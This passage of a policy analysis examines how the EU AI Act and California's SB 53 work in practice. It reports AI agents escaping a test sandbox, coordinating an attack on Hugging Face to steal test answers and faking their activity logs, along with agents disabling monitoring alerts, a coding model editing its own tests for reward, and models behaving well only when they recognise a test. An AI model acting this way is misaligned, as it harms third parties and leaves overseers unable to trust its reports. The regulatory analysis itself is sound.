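Passing tasks to the older model cuts the average loss by seven-eighths, but losses vary widely between customers. If the classifier diverted 60% of a security company's tasks, that company's completion rate would fall six percentage points to 74%.

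Strictly speaking, this drawback comes from controlling the model, not from aligning it, because a classifier leaves the model unchanged. Other drawbacks don't appear in test scores. For example, Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, a policy it says "carries real costs" with those customers.

Better alignment can also make a product more valuable. At Astra's launch, OpenAI claimed that the model understood users' intentions better, kept to the limits of a task more reliably and made fewer misleading claims about its own abilities. OpenAI said users could therefore delegate work to it with more confidence. These are a seller's claims, but the reasoning is sound. However, the public version is less useful to security specialists because it refuses advanced tasks such as writing working exploits.

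OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned that making a model more capable doesn't necessarily make it better aligned, and GPT-6.1 Astra's failure on honesty supports his warning. Customers already reward some alignment work, so a legal duty is likely to have more effect where a safeguard annoys customers but protects other people.

### How developers can avoid a duty

A developer may also rearrange its business so that a rule no longer applies. Yew and colleagues call this "avoision", conduct that is legal but defeats the purpose of the law. They describe how a developer could leave the EU AI Act's scope, qualify for an exemption or move into a category with lighter duties. In 2025 they found few documented cases under the Act, so they drew on examples from other industries.

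When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that didn't legally count as genetically modified. An AI company might similarly place a person between the AI and its decisions, so that the product arguably depends too much on people to count as an "AI system", even if that person approves nearly everything the AI suggests. This could avoid the Act's rules for applications but would hardly help with Article 55, whose duties apply to the model itself.

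Exemptions are also less useful for frontier models than for others. A company could publish a model's weights to avoid some documentation duties, but this exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. It could also label a commercial project as scientific research. Yew and colleagues compare this to Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption in the international whaling rules.

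Developers may find it easier to change a model's category. Chrysler designed a small car in 2001 to count as a light truck under American environmental rules, which were less demanding for light trucks. An AI developer could similarly present a new model as a variant of an old one. AIAL noticed that OpenAI had published a training summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is built on Luna and isn't significantly different, OpenAI may not have to publish a second summary. AIAL didn't know why OpenAI had published only one, so the missing summary doesn't prove that OpenAI was avoiding the rules. AIAL still plans to treat such models as separate because both probably pose systemic risk.

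A developer could also stay below a compute threshold or keep its strongest model for its own use. But Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that a model may fall under the Act even if its developer never releases it. Lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covers models in testing.

The courts' answer to that question could matter more for alignment than all the other loopholes. If the heaviest duties began only at release, a developer could postpone them by using its best model internally for longer. The model could still escape, even though the public would have less contact with it. Standart reports that an internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, played the main role in the Hugging Face attack.

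Avoiding the rules also costs money, and a developer that stays out of the EU gives up a large market. Paperwork and evaluations are a tiny part of the cost of a frontier model, so few leading developers would redesign a model just to escape them. They would have a stronger motive if a duty delayed a release by months.

### Whether the law protects voluntary promises

Some companies were weakening their safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect, and the law could slow this by holding developers to what they publish. An early test came in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, when Anthropic revised its scaling policy and weakened its pledge to stop work on new models.

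The law didn't prevent the change, since both SB 53 and the EU's Code let companies revise their frameworks. But it may have limited the damage, because California can still enforce the promises in Anthropic's separate SB 53 framework. Anthropic would then still have to meet a minimum standard, though one it chose for itself.

Competition with rivals that continue development is a more likely reason for the February revision than SB 53's incentive to promise less. The pledge was part of Anthropic's voluntary policy, so that incentive probably doesn't explain the change.

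Anthropic tightened some of its promises as well as loosening others. By the end of 2026 it had agreed to have evaluators inside the company and to wait a short time before using new models for research. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, remarks that much of what Amodei asked for in September had already become law in Europe in August 2025. The Code requires outside evaluators in most cases, but it doesn't give them an employee's access or place them inside the company. Anthropic's later promises therefore went beyond its legal duties, which its February revision had not breached.

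Later versions of the SB 53 frameworks will be more informative than this single case. If companies drop voluntary promises but keep the ones California can enforce, the law is probably holding them to a minimum standard. If they weaken the enforceable promises too, SB 53 is mainly giving the public a record of those changes.

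## Whether compliance makes models safer

A developer can keep its promises, file its reports on time and still lose control of a model. The best evidence on whether the rules prevent this comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was already subject to SB 53 and to the EU's Code of Practice, which it had signed, so the break-in tested both.

### The attack on Hugging Face

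OpenAI was testing how well two models could carry out cyberattacks. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that one of them was not yet public. The agents were meant to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers, apparently to steal the answers to the test. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published in Mission Local, reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

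The agents in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident cheated much as the coding model did when it edited its tests to earn a reward, but their cheating harmed another company. Branch (2026) points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off. *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* quotes the security researcher Dan Guido, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". He is right that containment failed, but better-aligned agents wouldn't have looked for a way to escape.

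| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity. Its agents also hijack a German website, which becomes public only in September |
| July | Agents attack Hugging Face. OpenAI tells the European Commission privately, according to Commission officials |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the attack |
| 2 August | The Commission gains the power to fine developers |
| 10 August | California's Office of Emergency Services tells legislators that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold |
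| Late August | The research groups METR and Redwood Research publish an outside investigation |
| September | California's attorney general opens an investigation and serves a subpoena |
| 16 November | The attorney general sues OpenAI |

### What OpenAI had to report

If the Commission officials are right, OpenAI probably met the EU Code's five-day deadline for reporting the breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI's compliance is more doubtful for the earlier incidents. The hijacked website was in the EU, yet in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI how many incidents there had been. It probably wouldn't have needed to ask if it had received a full report on each one.

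California required no report. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", because SB 53 counts a loss of control only if somebody is hurt. The faked logs look more like the deception that SB 53 does cover, but according to Mission Local, the duty to report deception applies only outside an evaluation, and these agents were being evaluated.

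An exception for evaluations is reasonable when a laboratory deliberately provokes deception, since it would otherwise have to report every successful test. The exception is much harder to defend once the agents have left the test and attacked another company. The gap may come from the law's original purpose. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature justifies incident reports as a way to monitor the "post-deployment impacts" of AI, and this attack happened before deployment.

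The attack has not yet changed SB 53. In August OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Governor Newsom then ordered state agencies to work out how to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). In November his expert panel recommended wider reporting and a 48-hour deadline. Legislators could propose bills from 7 December.

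### Whether full compliance would have prevented it

SB 53 could have prevented the attack only if OpenAI had promised a secure test environment in its framework and then built one. The law doesn't require such a promise, and companies report incidents only after they happen.

The EU's Code comes closer, because its rules against a model copying out its own weights call for a sandbox or an equally effective method. OpenAI had a sandbox, but the agents found a flaw in it. Full compliance would also have prevented this attack if the Code required the sandbox to contain the agents, but if it only required OpenAI to build the sandbox to the best current standard, OpenAI might have complied and still failed to prevent it.

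The Code may even add to the danger, because it says testers should have access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards. Testing that version is the right way to find out what the model can do, but it also puts the most dangerous version in the sandbox. A better rule would require stronger isolation as testers remove safeguards.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the strong isolation OpenAI introduced for training and testing took "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI added it after the attack, when the EU's duties had already applied for almost a year. This suggests that the duties, without fines to enforce them, hadn't pushed OpenAI to do the work earlier.

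*Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* argues that the remedies proposed since the attack, such as audits and evaluators inside the company, don't deal with sandboxes or the way companies run these tests. This criticism is too broad, because an auditor could check a sandbox if the law or the company's framework called for it. But it is useful to whoever writes the auditors' instructions.

The best opportunity to prevent the July attack was probably in May. If OpenAI had been required to report the irregular activity then, and a regulator had been able to halt the tests until the company found the cause, the attack might not have happened. A reporting requirement alone would have changed little, because OpenAI already knew about the activity and continued testing.

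Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. He was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in saying so. The bill's shutdown switch wouldn't have helped during the days when, according to Branch, nobody noticed the attack. Its annual audits might have helped if an auditor had tried to break out of the sandbox.

### SB 53's first year

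Besides the documents they publish, large developers send California reports of critical safety incidents and, normally every three months, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The public can't see either kind of report because the California Legislature exempted both from the state's public-records law.

The quarterly summaries could be the most useful documents SB 53 requires, because they cover models before release. OpenAI should have sent at least one by the time of the attack, unless it had arranged a slower schedule. Outsiders can't tell whether it sent one, or whether the summary mentioned the risk that agents could escape from a test.

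California was slow to set up its official incident reporting system. Early in 2026 the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released it and gave companies contact details to use in the meantime (Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*). The office will begin publishing annual reports on incidents in 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). Those reports will combine incidents and leave out names, so they won't show which developer had the most.

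At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted this problem. The law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

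In November 2026, almost a year after SB 53 took effect, its supporters were still explaining how it could produce good evidence about safety. That month Ziosi and twelve colleagues published a guide to putting the law into practice. They treat some basic questions as unsettled, including how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort the information they receive about incidents. They also want California to make sure the state gets enough information about serious incidents. One of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic, which shows how few people work on these questions.

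### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation of a breach came in February 2026, less than six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the company had left out safeguards that its own framework required for such a model. The safeguards are meant to stop models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities, so the complaint was directly about alignment.

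OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown this ability in testing. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, had read the same documents and thought the wording was clear.

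The watchdog had a good point about timing, because if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have corrected it before the release. OpenAI also wrote the condition, chose the test for it and judged the result. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and no public ruling seems to have followed. The case shows that publishing a framework can work as intended, since outsiders compared a promise with a release and found a possible gap. But the framework's unclear wording gave OpenAI its defence. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, considered a violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

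### California's lawsuit

California's suit over the Hugging Face attack relies on older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News. A coalition of 15 states had already demanded answers from the company in August (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The states wrote that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer protection and privacy statutes, City & State PA (2026) reported.

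Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He also says the company misled the public about its precautions. OpenAI responds that it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. It says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. No court has tested either side's claims.

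According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but didn't answer detailed questions about those cases. The complaint says the company responded to subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, even investigators with subpoena power struggled to get facts that OpenAI would have had to disclose automatically under a broader reporting duty.

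Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. If a court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation, the total would be only $200,000, though it might count them differently. The other demands are a greater threat to OpenAI. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. Such an order could require secure test environments and better monitoring, neither of which SB 53 requires.

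### Good grades and bad incidents

Anthropic's safety framework ranked first in the independent 2025 study by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, but in July 2026 the company disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, a configuration mistake had left supposedly isolated environments connected to the internet.

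The company with the best framework therefore had an accident much like OpenAI's. This doesn't make the grades worthless, because even the best score was low, and Anthropic may have run more tests or searched its records more carefully than its competitors. To find out whether better frameworks go with fewer accidents, researchers would need to know how many tests each company ran as well as how many went wrong.

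OpenAI and Anthropic signed the EU's Code and Meta refused, and agents from all three gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Here too, nobody can say whether signatories have a lower accident rate without knowing how many tests there were.

### Why passing a test proves little

A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than it would in ordinary use. Suppose 1,000 models take a test for dangerous behaviour, and 800 of them are safe and always pass. The other 200 are dangerous. Those that recognise the test behave well and pass, and the test catches 90% of the rest.

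| Dangerous models that recognise the test | Dangerous models that pass | All models that pass | Chance that a model that passed is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 820 | 2.4% |
| Half | 110 | 910 | 12% |
| 90% | 182 | 982 | 19% |
| All | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |

Before the test, each model had a 20% chance of being dangerous. A pass cuts that chance to 2.4% if none of the dangerous models recognises the test, but by barely a percentage point if 90% of them do. A failure is strong evidence of danger in every row, because only dangerous models fail.

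Repeating the test helps little if the same dangerous models recognise it each time. Suppose half of them always do. Those 100 models still pass after five rounds, so the chance that a model with five passes is dangerous is 11%, compared with 12% after one round. If instead the five tests differ so much that each dangerous model has a separate 50% chance of recognising each one, only about 10 dangerous models pass all five, and the chance falls to 1.2%. A law meant to produce reliable evidence should therefore put varying the tests ahead of adding more of them. The EU's Code goes some way towards this by requiring open-ended testing, while SB 53 leaves the choice to the developer.

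The agents in the Hugging Face attack behaved badly during a test in order to pass it. OpenAI was measuring their hacking skill and discovered by accident that they were willing to cheat. Developers and regulators should therefore study what models do in every kind of test, including those that have nothing to do with alignment. SB 53's exception for evaluations could keep much of that evidence from reaching the state.

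Monitoring a model while it works avoids the problem only if the monitor is reliable. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint cites two recent findings by OpenAI. In early October the company reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A lack of alerts, like a passed test, may therefore be weaker evidence of safety for the newest models than for older ones.

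### What each kind of check can find

Published documents, audits and incident reports reveal different failures.

| Failure | Published documents | Independent audit | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company skips a safeguard it promised | Sometimes, if it also publishes what it did | Yes | Only if an incident follows |
| The test environment has a flaw | No | If the auditor tries to break out | After agents have used the flaw |
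| Agents escape and the company doesn't notice | No | Possibly, from old logs | Only if the victim can report it |
| The model behaves well only in tests | No | Possibly, from training records and logs of ordinary use | Possibly, once it misbehaves elsewhere |

OpenAI learned of the July attack only after Hugging Face made it public, so a system that relies on developers' reports can miss the worst cases. Victims need a way to report too. The AI Office opened several channels in August 2026, including an anonymous one for whistleblowers. But according to Help Net Security, the general complaints form doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, and a separate channel for those duties is open only to companies that build on the model. A company attacked by a model it doesn't use would seem unable to use either, though it could still write to the AI Office.

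An audit can reveal the most, but only if the auditor is free to investigate. METR and Redwood Research examined only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed something wrong in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. So they could report in detail what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them.

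A METR employee told California's senate that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A legal right of access would matter most for the questions OpenAI kept out of the investigation, because a company has most reason to avoid those.

### How to measure a law's effect

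Comparing the number of reported incidents before and after a law takes effect would be misleading, because a good law also makes companies notice a larger share of them. Suppose agents escape 100 times a year and their developer notices 30% of the escapes, so it reports 30. A new law halves the escapes to 50 and makes the developer watch more closely, so it notices 60%. The developer reports 30 again, so the law appears to have done nothing.

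Few developers comparable to the regulated ones fall outside these laws. Companies below the legal thresholds make a poor comparison group because their models are mostly weaker and less able to escape.

A regulator could get a clearer answer by randomizing the order of its inspections. It could list the environments in which developers test their agents, inspect a random half immediately and inspect the rest six months later. Just before the second round, outside specialists would try to break out of every environment, using the same methods on each and without knowing which ones had been inspected. The comparison between the two halves wouldn't depend on what companies noticed or chose to report.

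If the specialists broke out of 40% of the uninspected environments and 20% of the inspected ones, inspections would have halved the failures. The regulator would need about 80 environments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. There are far too few frontier developers to run the trial company by company, but together they may have enough environments. Engineers who learned of a flaw in one environment would probably repair others too, so the trial might understate the benefit.

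This design would measure containment. Alignment would be harder to measure, because the outcome would have to come from ordinary work that the model couldn't mistake for a test. For the coding agent, researchers could count how often it used a password without permission while working for real customers. They could randomly assign some models to an outside evaluation before release, then compare their counts with those of the other models. Developers release so few frontier models each year that the trial would have to run for several years, and the models would change a great deal in that time.
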